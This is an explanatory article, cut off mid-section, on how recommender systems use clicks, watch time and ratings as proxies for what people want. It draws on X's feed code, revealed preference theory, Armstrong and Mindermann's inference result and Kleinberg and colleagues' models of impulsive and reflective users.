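# Computable proxies in recommender systems: how inputs, learning models and outputs encode assumptions about what people want

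## What a recommender system does and what a proxy is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. The items may be videos, posts, songs, news articles, products or job listings. Recommender systems pick the next video on YouTube, order the posts in social media feeds, and also run in web shops, music services and search engines. Researchers began building them in the early 1990s to deal with information overload. Konstan and Terveen's 2021 review, *Human-centered recommender systems*, traces the field to office workers of the late 1980s who complained of electronic junk mail while missing messages that would have helped them.

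People usually describe a recommender system's job as showing users what they want. A computer cannot detect wants directly, so designers use something it can record instead, such as a click, a minute of viewing, a star rating or an answer to a survey question. These substitutes are called proxies, and everything the system does afterwards is based on them.

### One recommendation from start to finish

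X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because outsiders can read the code behind its "For You" feed. The company published that code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and described the feed's stages in the notes to a later release on 15 May (X, 2026).

When a user opens the app, the system fetches a record of her recent activity (posts she liked, answered or shared) and facts about her account, such as whom she follows. One neural network converts her history into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents her inside the model, and a second network converts each post into an embedding. To find posts that suit her, the system multiplies her numbers by a post's numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the products. With two-number lists, a user at (0.9, 0.1) gets 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9), so the system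 selects the first post. Real embeddings are much longer. The small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers.

The candidates come from this search and from recent posts by accounts she follows. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from people she has blocked.

For each post that survives, a larger model estimates the probability of fifteen different actions. She might like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger over it, follow its author, mark it as not interesting, or report it. A scoring formula boils these estimates down to one number:

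score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15. The system lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and displays the top of the list. The user scrolls, likes one post and passes over nine. The system logs her likes and replies and starts the next request from that record, without ever having asked her what she hoped to find.

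Other large platforms work in a similar way. *E2E-GRec* (2025) divides the usual pipeline into candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking, with the ranking stage tuned to measures such as dwell time or click-through rate (the share of displayed items that users click). *TGR* (2026), a technical report from engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a four-stage pipeline as the industry's common design for a decade. Some companies have now replaced several stages with a single model that generates the recommendations, while *OneTrans-V2* (2026) keeps the stages but runs them as separate tasks inside one model. Both approaches still use proxies. *TGR* still reports its gains as clicks, watch time and advertising revenue.

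### Proxy, construct and formalisation

A proxy stands in for a construct, a term that *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes from the social sciences. A construct is something researchers care about but cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, using a measurement model, which is a rule that links the two.

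Jacobs and Wallach's simplest example uses a person's income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. If s is status, i is income and î is the income on record, the crudest measurement sets s = i and î = i. These are two separate assumptions, and either can fail while the other holds. Setting s = i leaves out wealth, education and occupation. Setting î = i assumes the record is accurate. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case, reported by Human Rights Watch, in which the British benefits system could count a £1,000 wage paid on 30 March and another paid on 29 April as a single month's income of £2,000, and cut the claimant's benefit accordingly.

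Both assumptions also apply to recommendation. A designer who uses watch time as a proxy for enjoyment assumes that people watch longer when they enjoy a video more, and that someone was watching during the logged minutes.

A proxy that fits its construct badly can cause harm. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures "employee quality" by past salary, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of quality. The best-known example in recommendation is clickbait. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader found the article valuable. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* points out that clickbait exists only because clicks and value can differ.

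Formalisation turns a purpose stated in words into a task with defined data, target and score. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2022) treats it as the first design choice in any recommender that works from the behaviour of many users. She writes that the "real" purpose may be to provide people with what they like, need or want, and that these are already three very different concepts. For example, a student on the night before an exam may like comedy clips, need the recorded lecture and want to sleep.

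A program can't act on that purpose directly, so the designers restate it. They may specify that the system receives data about the items this user engaged with before, or about the items that similar users engaged with. The restated task is itself a proxy for the purpose, and its terms still need definitions. A shopper who clicks on forty pairs of shoes and buys one has engaged with forty items if "engaged" means clicked, but only one if it means bought. "Similar" also depends on which traits the designers compare. A new mother and a grandfather who have bought the same pram are similar in their purchases but quite different in age.

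Hildebrandt concludes that inferences from such data may be very interesting, but that it is debatable whether anyone's likes, needs or wants can be reduced to them. She adds that searching for a perfect proxy will not settle the matter, since a perfect proxy would have to be identical to what it stands for.

People who build these systems can accept this point. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that held a workshop on the subject in 2020 with platform product managers among the guests, describes the same gap between the qualities designers care about and the data they have, such as clicks and comments. The workshop's organisers and Hildebrandt disagree about the remedy. The organisers have high hopes for better metrics, especially surveys. Hildebrandt grants that better proxies can mitigate the problem, but only if their designers also confront the commercial incentives behind the choice of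 proxy and give up naive assumptions about behaviour.

### Deciding what counts before counting

Formalisation depends on a more basic decision, which Hildebrandt (2023) illustrates in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* with the example of counting the cups in a building. The person counting must first decide what a cup is, including whether the word covers small glasses used for espresso or cups used only for soup. The answer depends on why they are counting. Following the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law, Hildebrandt concludes that quantification requires prior qualification, meaning that someone must decide which things fall under a word before anyone can count them. If the wrong objects are counted, the total may be correct but useless for its purpose.

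Liking is much harder to define than a cup. In her earlier article, Hildebrandt imagines measuring how many people like long hair. "Long hair" has to be defined by length and, since some dogs have it too, by species. "Liking" needs much more definition, because people understand it in different ways and much of that understanding is tacit. On a social network, it may be defined as a click on a thumbs-up icon, which she considers a very remote proxy. Whoever chooses that definition picks one interpretation over the others and leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by liking to get something a computer can add up.

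The code of the "For You" feed contains decisions of this kind. X uses "like" and "favorite" for the same button press, though the words don't mean quite the same thing in ordinary English. Its model also predicts the probability of a "dwell". The model treats a dwell as an event that either happens or does not, so somebody had to decide how long a pause must last to count as one.

A click log contains rows that software writes when something meets its definition of a click, each recording the user, the item and the time. Designers have decided whether an accidental tap counts and whether two quick taps make one click or two. They have also decided to leave out the user's reasons. Hildebrandt considers the objection that a click is a real event rather than a proxy, so a system that uses clicks works from raw data. The objection is partly right, because the user did touch the screen, and if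 a company cared only about clicks, a click would not stand for anything further. But the system works from the logged row rather than the touch itself, and calling that row "raw data" hides the designers' decisions by making it look like something found in nature.

This point about "raw data" is easy to accept without accepting Hildebrandt's wider attack on behaviourism, the tradition in psychology that studies people through their measurable behaviour, because it depends only on the fact that somebody designed the log. Hildebrandt also lists what usually determines the choice of proxy: the data must be available, preferably cheap, and easy to calculate with, and they must meet certain statistical requirements. A quantity can meet all of these criteria and still have little to do with the construct.

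### From ratings to engagement scores

The first recommenders relied on explicit feedback, which means answers people give on request, such as star ratings, thumbs or survey responses. *GroupLens*, a 1994 paper, presents a system for Usenet, the main discussion forum of the early internet. Readers rated articles they had read, and the system predicted their scores for other articles using the heuristic that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Ringo, a music recommender from the same period, gave new users 125 artists to rate on a seven-point scale. The Bellcore Video Recommender sent users a list of 500 videos to rate.

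A rating is a proxy, not the construct itself, even though the user has stated her opinion. When the Bellcore researchers had the same people rate the same videos again six weeks later, the two sets correlated at 0.83, where perfect agreement would give 1. The researchers used that figure to estimate a ceiling on how well any system could predict ratings, which seems sensible because a system can hardly predict people's ratings better than their own earlier ratings do.

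Most people did not bother to rate items. The alternative was implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and time spent, which software logs while users act. Konstan and Terveen recount that the GroupLens researchers found reading time to be a good surrogate for ratings. Reading time was accepted because it agreed with ratings, which were themselves a proxy for what people wanted. Businesses that bought recommenders also encouraged the use of behavioral measures. They might look at accuracy first, but they soon wanted to see click-through rates or added sales. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on a reader's click history.

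In 2006 the film service Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its recommendation algorithm by at least 10%, measured by how closely the predictions matched star ratings that the company had withheld. The contest drew hundreds of researchers into the field. Konstan and Terveen credit it with real technical progress but call the problem it set "largely irrelevant to users", who mostly need help finding something they have not yet seen.

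Platforms moved from single signals to combinations of them. Engagement usually means a group of behavioural measures of use (clicks, time, likes, comments, shares), and a combined engagement score is their weighted sum. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, a former Facebook data scientist found a file containing the weights. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, the file, taken at face value, made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets. Each weight multiplied a predicted probability, so a 1% chance of a reply added as much to the score as a 54% chance of a like.

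Platforms still use explicit feedback. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube listed survey responses among its signals, along with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes. Few users answer surveys, so platforms typically train a model to predict the answers people would give and add the prediction to the score.

### Where the choice of a proxy enters

Konstan and Terveen sort the questions about early recommenders into input, algorithm and presentation. A slightly finer division into input, model, target, list and test makes proxies easier to follow.

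Designers choose which behaviour to record as input. YouTube logs the videos a viewer ignores or dismisses as well as those she watches. A system that recorded only viewing could not distinguish a video she turned down from one she never saw. The model adds assumptions about how recorded behaviour relates to taste. GroupLens was based on the assumption that people who had agreed before would continue to agree. The search at X is based on the assumption that a post will interest a user if the numbers representing it align with those representing her. The target is the quantity that designers choose for the model to predict or, if there are several, the quantities and their weights.

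Turning scores into a list also involves a choice. The model at X scores each post independently of the other candidates, and the feed consists of the highest-scoring posts, apart from some filtering and the adjustment for repeated authors. This assumes that the best list is made up of the items that are best individually. *TGR* argues against this assumption on the ground that users experience an ordered list as a whole, in which one item affects the worth of the next.

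The last part is the test, the measure designers use to decide whether one version of the system is better than another. John Riedl, a pioneer of the field, used to say he could build a supermarket recommender with a very high purchase rate by printing a sign that read "buy bananas and bread". Those are among the most frequent purchases in American supermarkets, so the sign would score well, but almost every shopper would already have made up their mind about both items without it.

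## Why a click does not reveal a desire or a belief

A purchase shows what a shopper bought, but a designer needs a further assumption to conclude anything about what she wanted. The usual one is revealed preference, the assumption from economics that what people choose shows what they prefer. If a user has a cookery video and a news report on her screen and clicks on the cookery video, this assumption implies that she prefers it to the news report. Economists and philosophers have argued about the idea for nearly ninety years, and most of their objections apply to clicks as well as to purchases.

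### Revealed preference and its critics

Older economic theory explained purchases by utility, the pleasure or satisfaction a good gives its buyer. Nobody could measure utility, and by the 1930s many economists said they no longer relied on it. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson replied that even the most modern work still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from what people buy at given prices and incomes, and requiring only that their purchases be consistent.

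Economists now call his central requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she must never buy B when she could afford A. Suppose A holds four coffees and one tea, and B holds one coffee and four teas. When every drink costs £1, both baskets cost £5 and she buys A. Later, tea goes up to £2, so A costs £6 and B costs £9. If she then buys B, she breaks the rule, because she could have bought A for less. A person who keeps to this rule, and to a stricter version that Hendrik Houthakker published in 1950, buys as if she ranked all the baskets and always took the best one she could afford, so an economist can work out such a ranking from her purchases without asking her anything.

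According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, classical theory derives choice from preference, while revealed preference theory starts from choice and uses a preference ordering only to represent that choice formally.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) made the classic objection to inferring preferences from choices. He argued that the method makes sense only if there is something for choices to reveal, since otherwise it is hard to see why anyone's choices should be consistent. Nuno Martins explains that Sen calls this an "internal consistency" approach because it compares observed choices only with one another. Suppose a reader passes over a celebrity story while her colleagues can see her screen, then clicks on it at home. In a log that holds only lists and clicks, her choices look inconsistent. They make sense to anyone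 who knows that she cares what her colleagues think, but the log doesn't contain that information.

Sen's later essay *Rational fools* describes "definitional egoism", in which whatever a person chooses counts as what serves her best. She then pursues her own interest by definition, and nothing she does could show otherwise. Similarly, if a platform defines satisfaction as engagement, its users are by definition satisfied with anything they keep watching.

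Revealed preference theory has recently found new defenders among philosophers. Beck (2024) opposes this revival in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* and describes the core of the theory as the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. A common objection is that economists cannot say what a person chose without saying what the person took the options to be, which brings beliefs back into a theory that was supposed to do without mental states. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes a "limited mentalism" in how economists describe the options but argues that preference itself can keep a behavioural meaning. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different objection, that a pattern in choices cannot explain those same choices. She replies that explanations need not name causes and can also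 work by unifying many facts under one account.

By contrast, Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences and beliefs, like electrons, are real phenomena that nobody observes directly, and that this view best fits scientific practice.

Thoma's concession matters more for a feed than for a shop. A shopper who picks up bananas usually knows that they are bananas. A user who clicks on "You won't believe what this senator said" chose to find out what the senator said, but may get a slide show with advertisements, which is what the log records. A defence of the theory as economics also cannot show that satisfying users' preferences benefits them. If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, knowing her preferences does not tell a designer whether those choices did her any good. Yet when designers say that they give users what they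 want, they usually mean that the users benefit.

### One click, different beliefs and desires

A user deciding whether to click seldom knows exactly what she will get. Let *b* be the probability she assigns to the item being what she hopes for, and let *V* be its value to her if it is. Clicking takes some time and attention, whose value to her we set at 1. If she weighs these sensibly, she clicks when *b* × *V* is greater than 1.

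Ana sees a recipe by a cook she knows well. She is 90% sure she will like it, and a good recipe is worth 1.2 to her, so its expected value is 1.08. Bea sees a headline that hints at a new treatment for her illness. She gives it only a 20% chance of being real news, but real news would be worth 6 to her, so its expected value is 1.2. Both women click. If they judge the odds correctly, clicks like these will satisfy Ana 90% of the time and Bea 20% of the time, but a system that counts clicks gives the recipe and the headline equal credit.

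From a click, an observer can infer only that *V* is greater than 1/*b*. If *b* is 0.9, the item must be worth more than about 1.1 to the user, and if *b* is 0.2, it must be worth more than 5. An observer who knows neither *V* nor *b* therefore learns almost nothing about either one.

The problem is worse when people's beliefs are mistaken. Cleo also values a good recipe at 1.2 and thinks she has a 90% chance of getting one, but she is looking at clickbait and her real chance is 20%. On average she gains 0.24 and gives up 1, so each click leaves her 0.76 worse off, even though it looks just like Ana's.

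A platform can record more than the click. If Bea closes the page within seconds four times out of five, a designer might infer that she has about a 20% chance of being satisfied. He would be assuming that her expectations match her experience and that a quick exit means disappointment, although she may have found her answer in the first line. An economist in a laboratory has an easier job because she can offer people lotteries with stated odds, which headlines lack. Stated odds fix *b* and leave only *V* to discover.

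Clicks are also poor evidence of belief. Someone who opens an article claiming that the moon landings were faked may believe it, or may want to know what a relative has been reading. The recommender can correctly predict that this person will open the next such article even if its designers don't know whether the person believes the claim.

Thoma's way of describing options fits all this well. On her account, Bea's click could show that she prefers a one-in-five chance of good news to scrolling on, and she does prefer it. But designers who want to serve Bea need to know the size of *V* and the real odds, and they can learn from her click only that she accepted the gamble.

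### Perfect data would not be enough

The problem of inferring desires from behaviour remains even when the observer has all the behavioural data there could be. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this case in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what she does. The observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and has to split it into two hidden parts. One is her reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it. The other is her planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and lapses.

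Their first theorem shows that the policy does not restrict the reward function, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.

A viewer who watches cookery videos until midnight every evening may want exactly that and pursue it without error. She may also want nothing and watch by reflex, or loathe cookery videos and consistently choose whatever she loathes most. Each explanation fits every click she will ever make, so observing more clicks cannot show which is correct.

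Scientists normally deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation, and most of the paper is about why that fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. All three odd accounts of the viewer are very short by this measure, because a program that already contains her behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to add "and she wants exactly this" or "and she wants nothing". A friend would say that she enjoys cookery for an hour and is then too tired to stop. That account needs a longer program, because it has to describe her enjoyment and her weakness separately. A program of about the same length can also produce an account in which she wants the opposite of everything and plans backwards. The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first theorem, since it depends on a "reasonable"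 choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the results semi-formal.

They conclude that an observer has to bring in normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's wants or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. People make these assumptions all the time. Two friends of the viewer will probably agree that she stays up too late, so they must share some idea of what a lapse looks like. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of a man who is red in the face and shouting insults. Everyone assumes that he is angry and not having a good time, and hardly anyone would think to write that down as an assumption.

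The theorem only rules out inference from behaviour without any assumptions, which no sensible psychologist attempts. It does not make all assumptions equally good. But it does mean that a recommender which ranks items by expected engagement already contains a normative assumption, roughly that whatever a viewer does is what she wants. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that many inference methods make a milder version of this assumption, allowing for mistakes but treating them as random noise. A smoker who repeatedly tries and fails to quit does not fail at random, so such a method may conclude that he truly prefers to smoke.

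Asking people what they want does not avoid the theorem either, because answering a survey is also an action. To learn from the answer, a designer must assume that people know what they want and are willing to say so. That assumption is often far more reasonable than the one behind click counts.

Gorman and Armstrong also put numbers on the problem, using a simulated video recommender. Each video has five features that bear on the user's tastes, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Call the squared distance between a video and her tastes *D*, and the squared distance between the video and her weak spots *E*. She watches to the end with probability

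e^(−*D* − *E*)

and watching is worth 10 − 100*D* to her compared with doing something else. A documentary with *D* = 0.05 and *E* = 0.30 has a 70% chance of a full viewing. So does a cliffhanger serial with *D* = 0.30 and *E* = 0.05. The documentary is worth 5 to her and the serial is worth −20.

Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation for 150 users. When a system with full knowledge of each user always chose the video she was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of the videos and ended up about 2.4 points worse off per video. When a system always chose the video closest to her tastes, users finished only about 46% but ended up about 3 points better off. The sizes of these gains and losses depend on the scale Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they are not estimates of any real platform's effects. The formula is more useful than these figures because tastes and weaknesses enter it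 in the same way, which makes a finished video equally good evidence of either.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) describe the same difficulty from a psychological perspective in *The Inversion Problem*. In a pure prediction problem, the designer wants to know what someone will do. In an inversion problem, the designer wants to infer from behaviour a mental state that the data do not record. They think inversion problems are probably more common than pure prediction problems, and that builders of algorithms regularly mistake one for the other.

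Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps her supplied with milk and sometimes introduces her to foods she turns out to like. But she has a weakness for Doritos, and she used to limit herself by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that she finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags, and then more of them, and she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to. The manufacturer has no reason to cause this, since it sells pantries rather than crisps and wants her to recommend the product to her friends. The problem arises because the pantry accurately predicts how much she will eat, which is more than she wants to eat.

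Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare behavioural data with sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Clicks also require a theory that links them to the desires and beliefs behind them, but this is easier to overlook because a list of clicks seems readable without one. In both cases, more data improves predictions of further signals but does not replace the theory needed to interpret them.

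One proposed partial remedy is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking takes less thought than reading an article to the end or writing a comment. When quick and slow behaviours suggest different preferences for an item, designers have reason to suspect that the clicks do not reflect a considered choice. Giving more weight to the slower behaviours would help, but even the slowest behaviour in the log is not fully deliberate. To estimate what people would choose on full reflection, designers would have to extend the trend from quick to slow behaviours beyond the data, which requires a psychological theory that predicts the size of an effect. Most psychological theories predict only its direction, for example that haste makes people more prone to stereotypes.

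Another remedy is to ask a small number of people and apply their answers to many others. If a survey shows that fifty-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that eighteen-year-old athletes mind much less, the manufacturer can apply that difference to millions of customers it never asked. Inferring what people think or want from their behavior can be useful even when the inference is imperfect. Eye-tracking studies of search engine users found that people click on high-ranked results partly because they are ranked high. Search engines improved once engineers corrected for this, even though no one understood the rest of what searchers were thinking.

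These proposals are sensible, but the sonar comparison makes them seem easier to test than they are. A naval engineer can check the theory behind sonar by pointing the instrument at a wall and measuring the distance with a rope. There is no similar independent way to measure preferences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan admit in a note that "we cannot ever hope to measure true preferences", and they define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. Deliberateness is also an uncertain guide. A furious reply takes more time than a like, yet the person who wrote it may wish the next day that she had never seen the post.

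### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the pantry story mathematically. It assumes a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, so advertising cannot explain anything that goes wrong in the model. The platform can observe how long a session lasts but not how the user feels.

The user consists of two decision-makers, which they call system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. Four quantities describe what happens:

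- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the time spent on an item would have been worth elsewhere, here set at 1.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − 1. When the reflective self has had enough, the user may still be unable to leave, because every item that appeals to impulse carries her on to another. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of them costs her 1 and brings her nothing. Adding the phases together gives

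expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net utility = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*) = *v*/(1 − *q*) − expected length

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows about the weakness and stays away if the expected net utility is below zero.

With *v* = 1.5, two feeds can have the same average session length but different net utility. The snack feed has *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.9. Its users want 10 items and then watch 4 more on impulse, so a session averages 14 items and its net utility is 15 − 14 = 1. The absorbing feed has *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 12/13. Its users want 13 items and watch 1 more on impulse, so a session also averages 14 items, but its net utility is 19.5 − 14 = 5.5. The platform cannot tell from average session length that the absorbing feed gives its users more than five times the net utility of the snack feed.

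Now suppose that the platform keeps *q* at 0.9 and makes its items steadily more tempting, or "moreish", as Kleinberg and colleagues say.

| *p* | Expected items | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

An experiment that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 would show a 27% increase in session length. Anyone who treated longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction would adopt the change, although users had lost three quarters of their net utility. Sessions keep getting longer up to *p* = 5/6, where *p*/(1 − *p*) reaches 5 and cancels the value of the first phase. Beyond that point, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for feeds that change only in this way, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero. They connect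 the sudden exit with heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

Temptation isn't always bad in the model, because the quality that tempts people often also makes an item better. If *v* starts at 1.5 and rises by half a point as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the model's formulas show net utility climbing at first, from 5 to about 6.5 at *p* = 0.55, where sessions last about 11 items. Early experiments would therefore correctly show that more engagement meant happier users. But if the platform keeps pursuing longer sessions, it can reach about 19.5 items at *p* = 0.9, where net utility is zero.

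Session length and value can also diverge when users don't act on impulse. If *p* is 0, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 while lowering *v* from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles sessions from 10 items to 20 but reduces net utility from 5 to 4. Bland material that people don't tire of can therefore score higher than better material on the platform's engagement metrics.

Hildebrandt demands that designers confront commercial incentives. Doing so may be necessary, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that it would not be sufficient, because the platform in their model has good intentions and still favours whatever keeps users longest. They imagine a third party who writes a browser plug-in to re-rank a user's feed purely for her benefit. With only her behaviour to go on, the plug-in would favour the same content as the platform.

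The model assumes that items do not change over a session and that the user's tastes never change, so it leaves out addiction in the strict sense, in which past use alters how much a person needs. It also assumes that the reflective self forecasts very well. The user stays away whenever she expects to lose, so she can regret a particular evening but cannot lose on average. A user who visits by choice would therefore be worse off without the app, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments Kleinberg and colleagues cite, in which some people who stopped using social media seemed happier. To explain people who gain by leaving, the model would need a user who underestimates her own weakness.

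### Which self is the real one

All the calculations above count the reflective self's gains as the user's utility. Kleinberg and colleagues say that one could also describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and that they have chosen to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. Carey Morewedge, a behavioural scientist, makes the same choice when he distinguishes revealed preferences from the "normative preferences" that make up a person's true goals and values. Morewedge (2024) observes in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* that Netflix users put *Planet Earth* on their watch lists and then binge on *Bridgerton*. The watch list is not obviously the better guide to what they want, because many people list documentaries out of a wish to be the kind of person who watches them.

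The best evidence of what people want on reflection is what they do to restrain themselves. The pantry owner bought small bags and arranged her kitchen to make it harder to overeat later; she did not hide the salad from herself. When someone restrains one of her own impulses in this way, she shows the designer which of her conflicting desires she endorses, so he does not have to decide for her. But this argument covers only people who take such steps, and many people who scroll for an hour never have.

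Lyngs and colleagues imagine a company that wants to help people live their best lives. One employee, Harald, proposes minimising the regret that users report when they look back on their day. Randy, an executive, objects by asking who the company is to decide which desire should prevail, and says that sometimes people just want to indulge. Another colleague, Nichola, adds that regret is a poor guide because a person might have regretted the alternative even more. Outside the dialogue, Lyngs and colleagues note that what people say they want depends on how and when someone asks them. A designer who decides to trust users' reflective judgement therefore still has to choose between their opinion this evening and their average opinion over the past year.

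Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge research showing that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar surroundings. Their pantry owner doesn't want to give up Doritos entirely, and her treaty allowed for some. But in the two-system model, the pleasure of an impulsive view adds to the user's utility only if it also raises *v*.

Suppose that each item watched on impulse, after the reflective self has had enough, is worth 0.5 to the user instead of nothing. The snack feed's net utility rises from 1 to 3 and the absorbing feed's from 5.5 to 6, so the absorbing feed is still better for her. The two feeds are equal only if an unwanted item is worth 1.5, the same as a wanted one. If the user counts these small pleasures when she decides whether to visit, the *p* at which she stops visiting rises from 0.83 to about 0.91. The main conclusion therefore holds even if impulsive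 viewing has some value, as long as items people would rather have skipped are worth less to them than items they were glad to see.

The harder problem for designers is deciding how much weight to give what people think they should want. Morewedge warns that an algorithm tuned entirely to these "shoulds" could eliminate demand for the product, and he recommends a better balance between wants and shoulds. He does not say where the balance lies, and designers cannot determine it from behaviour, because they are trying to infer both wants and shoulds from that same behaviour.

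### The inverted proxy

Hildebrandt traces the design of recommenders back through behavioural economics to the behaviourist psychology of Pavlov, Watson and Skinner. People ordinarily take behaviour as a sign of something else, as when a dog's saliva indicates appetite or a ticked box indicates consent. She objects that behaviourism often reverses this relation, treating the measurable units as what is really there and words such as "appetite", "consent" and "thinking" as imprecise expressions for them. A user who ticks a box without reading the terms has, on the ordinary view, given poor evidence of consent, but on the reversed view she has consented, because "consent" is just an imprecise word for ticking the box.

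Hildebrandt argues that the error arises when people move from the modest claim that we only have access to what we can observe to the stronger claim that only what we can observe exists or matters. She sees why developers might like the stronger claim, because it promises to replace vague concepts with exact measurements. She also suspects that people who build these systems know that behavioural data are proxies, and that saying so would not help the business model that funds them.

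The charge does not fit several of the researchers discussed here. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, for example, base their whole argument on the difference between behaviour and mental state. They would still not fully satisfy Hildebrandt, who is nearly as critical of behavioural economics as she is of old-fashioned behaviourism. In her view, behavioural economics still treats people as predictable atoms, only irrational instead of rational. She prefers the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's account of intuition as a set of good rules of thumb that people develop to suit their surroundings. On that account, intuition usually serves people well, and "system 1" is a poor name for it.

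The charge that recommender teams mistake clicks for desires or beliefs is more accurate about what they do than about what they think. If a team trains a model on clicks, tests it on clicks and pays bonuses for clicks, it makes no difference to users whether anyone on the team thinks a click reveals a desire or a belief.

A modest behaviourist can fairly reply that we learn what strangers like only from what they do, including what they say. Physicists know electrons only by their effects but do not conclude that the effects are all there is, and a designer can likewise use clicks as evidence of liking without believing that liking consists of clicks. Hildebrandt would have little objection, and she says that some versions of behaviourism, such as George Herbert Mead's, avoid that mistake. A revealed preference theorist can instead keep "preference" as a technical term for a pattern in choices,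 as Thoma's behavioural interpretation allows, and use another word for what a person enjoys or needs.

The modest position is harder to apply, however. Suppose many heavy users of an app say in a survey that they regret the time they spend on it. Someone who holds the strong claim can ignore the answers, because on that view what people do is what they want. A modest behaviourist has to treat both the answers and the hours as evidence of what users want, decide how far to trust each, and accept that the hours may be misleading.

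## Inputs: which behaviour is recorded and how it is coded

Before a designer can weigh survey answers against hours of use, someone must decide which answers to request, which hours to log and what number to store for each. Hildebrandt points out that proxies enter a recommender twice, as the outcome the system predicts and as the features it predicts from. A model cannot learn anything about a person that its features leave out, and mistakes in coding those features carry over into what it learns.

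### Ratings

Although users supply star ratings themselves, a system that learns from them still depends on people using the scale in the same way, rating the same item similarly if asked twice, and choosing to rate items at all.

Suppose two people like a film equally, at 0.6 on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. One gives a thumbs-up to anything above 0.5 and the other only to things above 0.7, so the log records a like and a dislike for the same level of enjoyment. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses this problem in an artificially easy case where everyone values each item identically and only their thresholds differ. Even then, close items are hard to tell apart. If one film is worth 0.55 and another 0.60, only a person whose threshold falls between those values will rate them differently, and if thresholds are spread evenly over the scale, that is one person in twenty. A five-star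 scale has four thresholds instead of one, which cuts the minimum number of raters to a quarter. Real people also disagree about films, which probably makes the task harder.

Designers often correct for generous and harsh raters by subtracting each person's average. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = common appeal of the film + generosity of the user + personal match + noise of the occasion

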